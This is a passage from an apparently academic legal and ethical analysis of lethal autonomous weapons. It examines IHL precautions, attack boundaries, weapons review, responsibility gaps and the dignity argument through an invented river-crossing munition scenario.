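Fifteen people probably die in the last two cases, but no one clearly breaks the duty to cancel in either. An investigator would have to examine the commander's decision at 14:00. If families had been returning to the village every afternoon, the commander should have expected the harm, and the launch was unlawful. If nobody could have foreseen the bus, the commander probably broke no rule, unless choosing a munition without a link was itself a failure of precaution.

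So an army that stops watching may violate the duty to cancel less often without sparing any more civilians. The duty protects people only if another rule requires that someone, or at least some software, be able to carry it out. The best candidate is the first paragraph of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law, which interprets this as "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". The manual addresses cyber operations, but if the same standard applied at the river, forty minutes without any view of the road would be very hard to justify.

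If the headquarters software had launched the munition by itself, there would be no commander's judgement at 14:00 for the investigator to examine.

### How much counts as one attack

Most of these duties apply to each "attack". Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify where one ends and the next begins. This boundary rarely matters with a rifle, but it determines how many judgements a human has to make when using a reusable drone that carries ten bombs and searches for nine hours.

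If one activation is one attack, a single judgement at launch covers all ten strikes. This can distort proportionality, because the military gain from some strikes can offset excessive civilian harm from another. Suppose planners expect nine of the strikes to destroy a tank each and harm no civilians, and the tenth to destroy an empty supply lorry beside a bread queue and kill ten people. Some commanders would defend killing ten people to destroy nine tanks and a lorry, but hardly anyone would call the tenth strike proportionate if it were judged on its own.

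Judging each strike separately can also be misleading. Quéguiner describes planners who want to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge gains them little if the enemy can use the next, so each pilot's strike looks disproportionate by itself, although the whole operation may be lawful. It makes sense to judge strikes together when their military value depends on all of them succeeding. That reason doesn't apply to the drone's strikes on the tanks and the lorry, because destroying the tanks is just as useful if the drone leaves the lorry alone.

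Even in the bridge case, the overall plan does not excuse everyone who carries it out. In Quéguiner's example, a tank driver about to fire at one of the bridges sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter beneath it. The driver must at least suspend the attack until they have left or someone confirms the order in light of the new facts. A drone that bombs the bridges without human intervention would need some way to detect such a change in circumstances and suspend its attack.

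Article 51 also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The drafters had area bombing in mind, but a mission framework that covers every military vehicle in a town for nine hours raises much the same concern, because nobody considers the surroundings of any particular vehicle.

The problem grows with time. At the same invented rate, the chance that the scene has changed since launch is about 99% after nine hours, and a sentry gun could stay switched on for months. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the questions states still have to answer include how far in advance, and from how far away, people may make the evaluations that IHL requires.

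The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, which is probably the best solution so far. It allows one person to judge several strikes at once, but only if that person can foresee each of them. A commander might foresee two strikes on an empty plain within fifteen minutes, but not ten strikes in a town over nine hours. By contrast, if a general switched on the headquarters software at the start of a war and everything that followed counted as one attack, that single decision would cover every strike until the war ended, and Article 57 would require almost nothing of anyone else.

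### Weapons review

Article 36 is the one rule that people can satisfy completely before activation, because it concerns the weapon rather than a particular attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might conclude that the munition is lawful over an empty plain but unlawful in a town.

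The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 submission, cites this duty to argue that IHL has no gap where autonomy is concerned. A weapon that cannot comply with the law is already prohibited, as Finland has also pointed out. But other states can't check the reviews. In a 2013 passage reprinted in the ICRC's casebook, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described review as "internal introspection, not external inspection". States do not have to publish the results, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that relatively few states are known to conduct reviews regularly.

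Autonomy also makes a review harder. Reviewers of a rifle can leave questions of distinction to the soldier, but for the river munition they have to assess the target profile and the matching software themselves. If the software changes after the review, their findings may no longer hold. Jensen accepts that a weapon which learns or adapts on the battlefield needs follow-up reviews. When the headquarters software adds fuel trucks to its own profile, the result is in effect a new weapon that nobody has reviewed.

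### Whether the law requires a human judgement

States disagree about whether software may make these judgements. Switzerland argued that IHL was "undoubtedly conceived with States and individual humans as agents" in mind. The ICRC and many states of the Non-Aligned Movement share its view that only a person who understands the situation and can answer for the decision can apply terms such as "excessive" and "feasible". On this view, better sensors would not remove the need for a person, because the law requires human judgement as well as the right result.

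The United States holds that human control is a means of complying with the law, not a separate rule. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney argued that existing treaties aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that human control is useful insofar as it serves them. Estonia and Finland took a similar position in 2018. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list Australia among the states that see the limits on autonomy as mainly technological, although Australia also belongs to a group that considers only humans responsible for applying the law.

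Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and Jensen argues that nothing in its text prevents a machine from carrying it out. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, says the same of proportionality. Lawyers test proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided, but Kurosaki thinks the standard need not depend on human commanders.

Jensen also quotes a practical objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A system that learns proportionality needs precisely labeled examples, but the law's terms may be vague on purpose, so that people can argue about a decision afterwards. This is a serious problem for any software that would weigh lives against military advantage by itself, but a smaller one for the two-person limit, because a commander has already done the weighing.

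Both sides agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This is one of the eleven guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019, which Blanchard and Goussac summarise. Both sides also expect users to foresee whether a weapon's effects would be unlawful. The United Kingdom's position is between the two, because it thinks existing law is sufficient but also that human judgement "will always be necessary".

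If software made fewer unlawful strikes than any human in every situation where an army might use it, the American argument would allow the army to do without human judgement, but the Swiss argument would not.

State practice supports the American side on whether IHL requires a human to judge every target. As several states noted in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, armed forces have used automatic air and missile defences for decades without legal controversy. If IHL had such a requirement, we would expect someone to have objected. But these weapons mostly attack missiles and aircraft, where they are unlikely to misjudge a surrender, so their use provides little evidence about the law on weapons that seek out people or vehicles on a road.

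On another point, the wording of Article 57 supports the other side. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" are people, and Jensen's own argument depends on this. Jensen answers the charge that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable by saying that the phrase includes the commanders who send them into battle. This is true of the river munition, since a commander chose the crossing and ordered the launch, but the argument fails for the headquarters software because no commander planned or decided upon that attack. Jensen could answer that whoever installed the software decided on everything it did later, but then one decision would again cover a whole war.

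Existing law therefore probably requires a human to decide on each attack, but it does not clearly require a human to decide on each target. Such a rule would prohibit fully autonomous operation and allow the Harpy. Its effect on weapons between these two depends on how much counts as one attack.

### Whether machines could comply better than soldiers

Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, starts from the many violations that humans have committed in real wars. A robot does not hate, panic or get tired, and it has no instinct to survive. Soldiers often kill to avoid being killed, but a robot can hold its fire until the last moment, when the facts are clearer. Sassòli also thinks it is more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire.

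Governments have made similar claims. Australia sees "distinct benefits" in autonomous technology for avoiding civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. A United States working paper submitted to the GGE in 2018 gave examples, including munitions that disarm themselves, software that shows commanders where civilians are, automatic target identification, and robots that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

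Most of these benefits do not require a weapon that selects its own targets. A munition can disarm itself after a human has chosen its target, and a map showing where civilians are helps any commander. A remotely piloted drone also lets its operator hold fire, since the operator is far from the battle. Only automatic identification and engagement directly supports the case for autonomous weapons, and that case depends on how accurate the software is.

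Sassòli explicitly limits his argument to machines that can perceive the information they need, apply the law to it, and do nothing their makers did not want. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2014, and engineers could probably train the munition to recognise a white flag. Facts that are not visible from the air, such as who is inside a bus, are harder to perceive. An enemy will also use decoys and false signals to try to make the machine do what its makers did not want.

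Sassòli also requires constant updates on military advantage, so that the system can identify what is still a military objective and what harm would be proportionate. This condition is awkward for defenders of autonomy because it needs a communication link, and they value autonomy largely because it works without one. A munition with its radio off fails the condition as soon as the situation at headquarters changes. It could come close to meeting it only on a flight so short that the military advantage is unlikely to change.

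Sassòli also asks for agreed measures to compare machines with humans, and the result depends on what the machine is compared with. Suppose soldiers would wrongly attack five in every thousand civilian vehicles and the munition two in every thousand. The munition is safer than the soldiers, but if it attacks only when an operator also approves, and their errors are independent, the rate falls to 0.005 × 0.002, or one in 100,000. The real benefit would be smaller because automation bias keeps their errors from being fully independent. Requiring both to agree also lets more tanks escape. If each would independently overlook one tank in ten, 19% would escape instead of 10%. Still, the law requires feasible precautions, so the munition alone should be compared with the munition plus an operator whenever an operator is feasible.

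Another weakness of the argument about emotions is that a robot that lacks the hatred to commit a massacre in revenge also lacks the scruples to refuse an order to commit one. Quéguiner's tank driver must disobey, at least for a while, when civilians appear under the bridge. An army could program a robot to refuse some orders, but the people who give unlawful orders may also control the settings.

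The argument that autonomous weapons would comply better with the law is therefore good for narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles, where the machine can measure what matters and humans are too slow. It is much weaker for the river crossing. In both cases, it shows at most that autonomous weapons could produce more lawful results, and the law may still require a human judgement.

### The Martens clause

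Opponents of autonomous weapons also rely on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Its modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, provides that where treaties do not cover a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, the two standards in the Martens Clause. In its view, humanity requires compassion and ethical judgement, which machines lack. Many governments, experts and members of the public have objected to letting machines decide to kill. Some supporters of the argument go further and treat the clause as a peremptory norm, a rule that overrides any treaty and that states cannot waive.

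The replies collected by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac challenge each part. A weapon without feelings might strike more precisely and so treat people more humanely in practice. Russia listed an operator's "ethical, religious or moral attitudes" among the human risks that such weapons remove, which is nearly the opposite of the Human Rights Watch position. On public conscience, opinion is not unanimous, and nobody has settled whose conscience counts or how to measure it. Kurosaki reverses the argument from the clause, reasoning that if its purpose is to protect civilians and combatants, it supports whichever weapon protects them best.

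Lawyers also disagree about what the clause does. On the weakest view, it is only a reminder to states that custom still applies where a treaty has no rule. On a middle view, it helps interpret unclear rules, and on the strongest view, it makes humanity and public conscience sources of law in themselves. The middle view seems most persuasive here. The clause gives a reason to read "those who plan or decide" as people, and to read "should recognise" in a way that protects a surrendering soldier whom nobody is watching. It is a weak basis for a complete ban, because states such as the United Kingdom can answer that IHL already covers these weapons. The objection that killing by machine violates human dignity does not depend on the answer to that legal question.

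### Lethal force outside armed conflict

Police officers and border guards work under human rights law, which is much stricter than the law of armed conflict. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, even one who is asleep. Outside war, officers may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must use milder means when those would work, and normally give a warning first.

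Outside armed conflict, a target profile is of little use, because belonging to a category never justifies killing someone. An officer has to judge what a particular person is about to do, and nobody can make that judgement before the person arrives. Limiting where and when the weapon operates does not remove the need for that judgement. A sentry gun that lawfully guarded a border during a war could therefore become unlawful when the war ended, even if its settings and the people who walked past it stayed the same.

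## Who answers for an attack no human intervened in

If a munition with no radio kills civilians, investigators can't ask what the attacker saw and intended, as they could with a soldier, because nobody saw or intended anything when it struck. They have to look for someone responsible earlier in the operating sequence. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that investigators may find nobody, and call this the responsibility gap.

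### How the gap would arise

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Blame depends on control, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or prevent. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

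Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which terrain is safe, and drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer didn't write the rule that led to it, because the rover's software formed that rule on Mars. A mistake doesn't prove that a machine that learns by trial and error is defective, since it has to make mistakes to learn. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so society will have to face the gap in responsibility.

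The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion for war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Put together with Matthias's point about control, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for a death only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
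2. Programmers cannot foresee what a weapon will do once it revises its own rules, and they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.
3. The commander who sends the weapon does not control its choice of target, and the more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
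4. An operator who can neither predict nor stop the weapon has no more control than the commander.
5. The machine cannot bear the blame, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and nobody knows how to make a machine suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.
6. So nobody deserves blame for the death.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody answerable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Human Rights Watch found no plausible way to close the gap in legal accountability in 2015 and called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons.

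Steps 2 and 3 are much more convincing for some weapons than for others. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to long-range artillery, where the person who orders the fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. The Harpy's library of radar signals does not change in flight, so Matthias's point about rules nobody wrote does not apply to it.

### One bus, two missions

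Suppose a commander sends the river munition over the twenty square kilometres for forty minutes, with its radio off and a target profile for armoured vehicles. It hits a bus and kills thirty civilians.

In the *approved mission*, the software cannot change these limits. It mistakes the muddy bus for an armoured personnel carrier. The commander's log contains the profile, the strip, the time limit, the test results and the scouts' latest report.

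In the *widened mission*, the software can revise its own target list. After twenty minutes without finding any armoured vehicles, it adds buses, because its earlier data showed enemy soldiers often travelling in them. No human validates the change, and the munition correctly matches a bus to a profile that nobody has seen. The log still contains the commander's limits, but the weapon is no longer following them.

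### Intent and knowledge

Attacking civilians is a war crime under the *Rome Statute* (1998), the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The commander of the approved mission meant to destroy tanks. At the error rate used earlier, the munition had about an 18% chance of wrongly matching some civilian vehicle. Knowing of that risk is very different from knowing that civilians will die, so the court would probably have to acquit.

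If an official approves fifty such missions, the chance of at least one wrongful match is over 99.99%. The official can therefore be practically certain of a wrongful match without wanting one. Judges would probably resist convicting on that basis alone, because every air force that drops enough bombs knows that some will go astray.

The court's judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 covers people who foresee a risk and accept it, a state of mind lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. Badar recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* that a pre-trial chamber held in 2007 that it does, but that the chamber avoided relying on the concept in another case the next year. The Case Matrix Network reads the article as excluding recklessness and gross negligence.

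Recklessness may be enough elsewhere. Under Additional Protocol I, certain attacks count as war crimes only if they are "wilful", and the criminal lawyer Marta Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that lawyers have interpreted this to include recklessness. A national court applying that standard could ask whether the commander knew about the 18% risk and had a good reason to accept it. A commander who didn't bother to exclude the village, which would have cut the risk to 9.5%, would have a weak defence, while one who had excluded it and had a fresh report of a tank would have a much better one.

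In the widened mission, the court would have to ask whether the commander knew that the software could add targets. The risk of mistaking a bus for armour is irrelevant here, because that mistake did not cause the strike. A commander who knew this accepted a risk that nobody could estimate. If the army had never mentioned the feature, suspicion would fall on whoever approved software that could add targets without human validation. That official may have signed the approval years earlier, without knowing about the river crossing.

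A prosecutor would struggle to connect that signature to thirty deaths. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) separates causation, the factual chain of events, from attribution, the judgement of who should bear legal responsibility. The official contributed to the strike, but guilt also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness about what happened. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) adds that even causation may be impossible to test if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its output.

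Both missions raise another difficulty, because neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute defines a separate war crime of striking military and civilian objects without distinction. Bo considers this the most likely violation with autonomous weapons. International courts have prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians, but firing at a crowded area without caring what is there involves a different state of mind from aiming at civilians. The commander of the approved mission neither aimed at civilians nor fired without caring what was there.

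### Command responsibility

Article 28 looks like a way around Article 30, because it makes military commanders criminally responsible for some crimes they did not intend. It applies when a commander knew or should have known about a crime their forces committed, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it to the authorities.

Command responsibility depends on a relationship between a superior and a subordinate, and a munition is not a subordinate. This is the first of several obstacles to applying the doctrine to weapons that Spadaro (2023) sets out in *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. Rethinking SLIC, a project on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that the doctrine also requires an underlying crime, which a robot with no guilty mind may not be able to commit. A commander could ground the fleet to prevent the munition's next attack, but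 could not have the munition tried for an earlier one.

The doctrine still applies when a person misuses the weapon. If the commander of the approved mission had knowingly launched it at civilians and a general had ignored the warnings, the general could be guilty under Article 28. In the widened mission, if no human subordinate committed a crime, there is no crime for which the doctrine can hold the general responsible. Spadaro still considers the doctrine useful for defining what a superior must supervise.

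Armies have always divided decisions, and courts can convict several people for their parts in one crime. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that no single actor can definitively be responsible because developers, operators and the machine divide the decision among them. In the approved mission, it is still clear who chose the profile, the strip and the forty minutes.

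### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, it answers for all acts of its armed forces' members and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect this responsibility.

The approved mission is easily attributed to the state because an officer authorised the launch. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that this authorisation always keeps the state responsible for an autonomous weapon's effects. For systems that can change their own rules beyond a predetermined framework, it suggests treating the weapon as a state organ, as the law already treats a soldier. The state would then answer for the widened mission even though nobody authorised an attack on buses. Kayser and Denk report that Poland wanted states to be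 responsible for more than the use of such weapons, including their development, production, storage and transfer.

But a state is responsible only if it broke a rule. In the approved mission, it can argue that the commander took every feasible precaution and that the strike was an honest, reasonable mistake, which may not be a violation. That defence is much weaker in the widened mission, because no human mistook the bus for a military target. The state therefore faces more legal risk in the widened mission, even though it is also the mission where convicting anyone is hardest.

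| Who might answer | Approved mission | Widened mission |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Guilty if they meant to hit civilians or knew it would happen; some courts may also convict for recklessness | Probably only if they knew the software could add targets, and the court accepts recklessness |
| Engineers and procurement officials | Possibly, if they hid known errors | The likeliest suspects, but hard to connect to this bus |
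| Commander's superiors | Under Article 28, if the commander committed a crime they should have prevented or punished | Probably not under Article 28, if no human subordinate committed a crime |
| State | Responsible if the attack broke the law; may plead a reasonable mistake | Responsible, with a weaker plea of mistake |

### What the recorded decision changes

The log of the approved mission may well clear the commander, but with it a court can examine a particular person's decision about a particular place, using the information that person had. Investigators can also run the same software on pictures of the bus to find out whether it matches the profile. This would help with the Holy See's worry, again reported by Kayser and Denk, that users of these weapons would find it "easy and tempting" to blame a technical malfunction.

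Recording every change the software makes would also help in the widened mission, but only to explain the strike. The log would show when the software added buses to the list. It would not contain anyone's reasons for thinking that buses were lawful targets, because no person decided to add them. If the munition had instead stopped for approval and an officer had agreed to add buses, investigators would have that officer as a suspect.

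This also means that the early limits have to be narrow enough for the person who sets them to foresee what they permit. If the commander had approved "any vehicle that may be useful to the enemy" for as long as the fuel lasted, the log would contain a signature but hardly any decision to examine.

### Blaming whoever deployed it

One reply to Sparrow is that people who release a weapon they cannot predict are reckless, and so deserve blame for what it does. Drunk drivers do not choose whom they hit, but we still blame them for the deaths they cause. *The Soldier's Share* (2023) likewise argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among its members.

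The commander of the approved mission took a risk that tests had measured, and may have had good reasons to. Whoever knowingly released the software of the widened mission accepted a risk of unknown size, so the charge of recklessness fits that person much better. The charge therefore works best as a reply to Sparrow in the case where his argument looked strongest. But the reply is mainly a moral one, since the International Criminal Court may not accept recklessness, and it fails if the person who launched the weapon did not know what it could do.

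Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who had done so would have a strong reason to ask whether the software could add targets. But consent does not make someone guilty, so a criminal court should not convict a general merely for volunteering.

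In *Tekoälyn käytön eettisiä kysymyksiä sotilasjohtamisessa, erityisesti käytettäessä tappavia autonomisia asejärjestelmiä*, Häyry reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He suggests assigning legal responsibility wherever it would best deter the killing of civilians. That would probably mean holding senior commanders and politicians responsible, since the people who press the button have little choice. Häyry also notes that, in practice, it is unclear who would punish the politicians.

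### Compensation without fault

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that criminal law leaves a gap, concluding that nobody is directly liable for a violation if nobody intended it or acted recklessly. She proposes making states pay. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and under strict liability the victim need not prove that anyone was at fault.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state must pay €3 million whenever a munition hits a civilian vehicle, and that every wrongful match leads to one such strike. At an 18% risk of a wrongful match, each launch costs an expected €540,000 in compensation. Excluding the village lowers the risk to 9.5% and the expected cost to €285,000. This gives the state a financial reason to exclude the village, even if no court would have called the original plan reckless.

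The scheme would help the families in both missions if it also covered reasonable mistakes. It would do less to change the behaviour of a rich state that considers €540,000 an acceptable price for a chance of hitting a tank. Part of the purpose of a criminal conviction is to condemn the wrongdoer, and compensation does not do that. Enforcing a right to compensation would also require a tribunal or fund that states had agreed to in advance, because foreign courts usually grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

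### Ordinary accidents also go unpunished

Heller (2023) argues that the accountability gap is not new. It is not a war crime when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is a tank. On this view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if their gap is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

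Whether the munition's gap is larger depends on whether we count unpunished attacks or measure their share of all wrongful attacks. In the earlier invented example, soldiers wrongly attack five in every thousand civilian vehicles and the munition wrongly attacks two. If courts punish one in ten of the soldiers' wrongful attacks and none of the munition's, 4.5 of the soldiers' attacks per thousand vehicles go unpunished, compared with two of the munition's. The munition's gap is therefore smaller by number but larger by share, since all of its wrongful attacks go unpunished, compared with 90% of the soldiers'. Someone who wants fewer civilian deaths should care about the number, but Sparrow cares about the share because he thinks each victim's family is owed an answer.

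Bo agrees that courts have tried few cases about unlawful attacks in battle, but denies that this is inevitable. She blames a lack of political will and laws written mainly for intended harm, among other things. She also rejects the comparison, because people and software increasingly produce errors together and there are few statistics on how often humans alone choose the wrong target. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that psychologists have studied human error extensively, and that the state wanting to use the weapon must prove that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do.

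Heller is right that an unpunished accident is not by itself a reason to ban a weapon. But his comparison is much easier to make for the approved mission, because testers can measure how often a fixed profile matches a bus but not the error rate of a target list the software has not written yet.

### Blaming the nearest person

Courts could also close the accountability gap by convicting the wrong person. Suppose the radio works during the approved mission, and an operator has the 10.5 seconds calculated earlier to abort the dive. The operator trusts the software's label because of automation bias and doesn't abort, and the weapon destroys the bus.

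Whether failing to stop a weapon is a war crime depends on the court. According to Bo, most national criminal laws treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The Rome Statute has no such general rule, and its drafters deleted a provision on omissions. Even where the rule exists, the person must have been able to act, which should protect an operator who had no realistic chance of recognising the bus.

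It may not protect them in practice. Bo cites research on aviation which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot as automated systems took over more of the flying. When she wrote in May 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, but she expects future cases to focus on failures of supervision, because humans increasingly act as supervisors. An Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot tactical director is a milder example of holding a supervisor responsible.

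Bo also borrows the term "forced error" for a human mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable. If an army gives one operator twelve alerts and time to judge three, the operator will probably fail to recognise that one of them is a bus, and replacing the operator will not help. Investigators therefore need a record of what the operator could see, how many alerts were waiting and how many seconds were left, as well as which key the operator pressed. Without that record, the officer who planned the workload can blame the operator.

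## The ethical objections to removing humans entirely

Some critics would object to the river-crossing munition even if it never mistook a bus for a tank and courts always found the right person to blame when something went wrong. They think a machine should not decide who dies, however accurately it does so, and most of them include enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Improving the software cannot resolve this objection, but tight limits set by humans might, depending on what exactly is wrong with killing by machine.

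Older ways of killing people from a distance are useful comparisons. Some objections concern only weapons that target people. The munition in the earlier examples targets vehicles, so this section adds a hypothetical version, which the same army also has, with a target profile for soldiers on foot.

| Case | What people decide | Longest gap between the last human decision and a death | Why this victim dies |
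|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | To hit a position where a scout has seen soldiers | About 30 seconds | They were at that position |
| Anti-personnel mine | Where to bury it | Years | They stepped on it |
| River munition, armour profile | The class of vehicle, the strip and the forty minutes | 40 minutes | Their vehicle matched |
| River munition, infantry profile | The same limits, for soldiers on foot | 40 minutes | Their body and equipment matched |
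| Headquarters software | To switch it on | The rest of the war | They matched a rule that no person approved |

### Dignity

Christof Heyns made the best-known version of the dignity argument in a 2013 report to the United Nations. Heyns assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could comply with the law and would save lives on average, and asked whether it would still be wrong to let them determine whom to kill. The reasoning has four steps:

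1. Even in war, a human being has to make the decision to use lethal force, and has to take on the cost of each life lost as part of making it.
2. Machines cannot take on that cost, because they "lack morality and mortality".
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, no human has deliberated about that death.
4. The killing is therefore wrong, even if the weapon is accurate and the victim is an enemy fighter.

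Heyns called this an overriding consideration, meaning that if the argument succeeds, no gain in accuracy can outweigh it. For comparison, the report noted that machines help umpires judge whether a ball is out but do not decide court cases, and that legal systems are reluctant even to try people in their absence.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in 2012. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains that Asaro contrasts the rules of war with the rules of chess. He argues that the rules of war need interpretation, so taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement, and any death without one is arbitrary.

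These arguments combine two objections, which Sharkey separates by drawing on a report for the Böll Foundation. The first is that a killer has a duty to think before killing. The second is that the victims have nobody whose humanity they can appeal to.

The complaint about the victims is the weaker one, because soldiers under artillery fire can't appeal to anyone either, and the gunners, kilometres away, never see them. Sparrow makes this point in *Robots and respect*, even though he wants a ban. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to people in war, we must aim it at them as persons, and so maintain a relationship with them even while trying to kill them. If an autonomous weapon is an agent that makes its own decisions, that relationship is missing, but if it is a tool, the relationship is between the victims and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise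 missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If people who use these weapons can still respect their victims, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow admits that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

Early limits answer the complaint about the killer only if we read the first step loosely. If a human must weigh *each* life, the river munition is wrong, because the commander does not know of the crew it will kill. But most artillery fire is then wrong too, since gunners shelling a wood do not consider each person in it. If a human only has to decide to use lethal force against a group of people, and to think seriously about the harm their deaths will do, the commander at the river can do that before launch. The headquarters software fails on both readings, because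 nobody decided to attack anyone at the crossing. So the dignity argument condemns either fully autonomous operation alone or much ordinary warfare too. Heyns (2017) later accepted that humans stay in the wider decision-making loop when they activate such a weapon, but did not think this was enough.

Other critics complain that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. Sharkey quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who called it "a squishy, subjective notion" in a dispute about medical ethics. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects to calling every immoral act a violation of dignity, and ties the word to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. By that standard, soldiers have a weak complaint, because they know what war involves and can sometimes opt out. Civilians have a stronger one, because living under weapons they cannot predict may cause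 them severe dread, though remotely piloted drones cause dread too. Early limits reduce this dread only if civilians know about them, and an army will not usually tell civilians which area its munition is searching.

Sharkey also supports a ban, but concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending human dignity and that their opponents should not rely on dignity alone. That seems right, unless someone can explain why an autonomous munition offends dignity in a way that an artillery shell does not.

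In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins treat soldiers as parties to a kind of contract. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked and gains permission to attack enemies who have done the same. But people can give up this right only to someone who can bear duties in return, which requires understanding what a life is worth and being able to refrain from attacking. A machine can't bear such duties, so no soldier has given it permission to attack. A commander can't pass the permission on to the machine either, just as a client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm.

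This argument does not condemn guns or artillery shells, because the soldier does the targeting. It is less clear who does the targeting at the river, where the commander chooses the class of target and the software picks out the individual. If choosing the class counts as targeting, the munition is like the gun. But if targeting means picking out the individual, the munition is like the other accounting firm, and no limit on area or time will remove the objection. The second reading is more natural, so the argument probably applies to the bounded munition too. The argument also depends on the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, which Skerker and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. They take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save.

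### Respect as a convention, and what surveys find

Sparrow also answers the comparison with missiles by arguing that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. If people generally understand killing by robot as treating human beings like vermin, an officer who sends the robot expresses contempt, whatever the officer feels. This holds even if a helicopter crew might have killed the victim with the same missile. Sparrow concedes that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics might like, because it depends on what people happen to think.

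In surveys, most people say they oppose fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about using such weapons in war, and 55% were opposed while 26% were in favour. In late 2018 Ipsos surveyed online panels in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that, unlike existing drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about using them in war. 61% were opposed and 22% were supportive. Of the opponents, 66% agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% agreed that they would be unaccountable.

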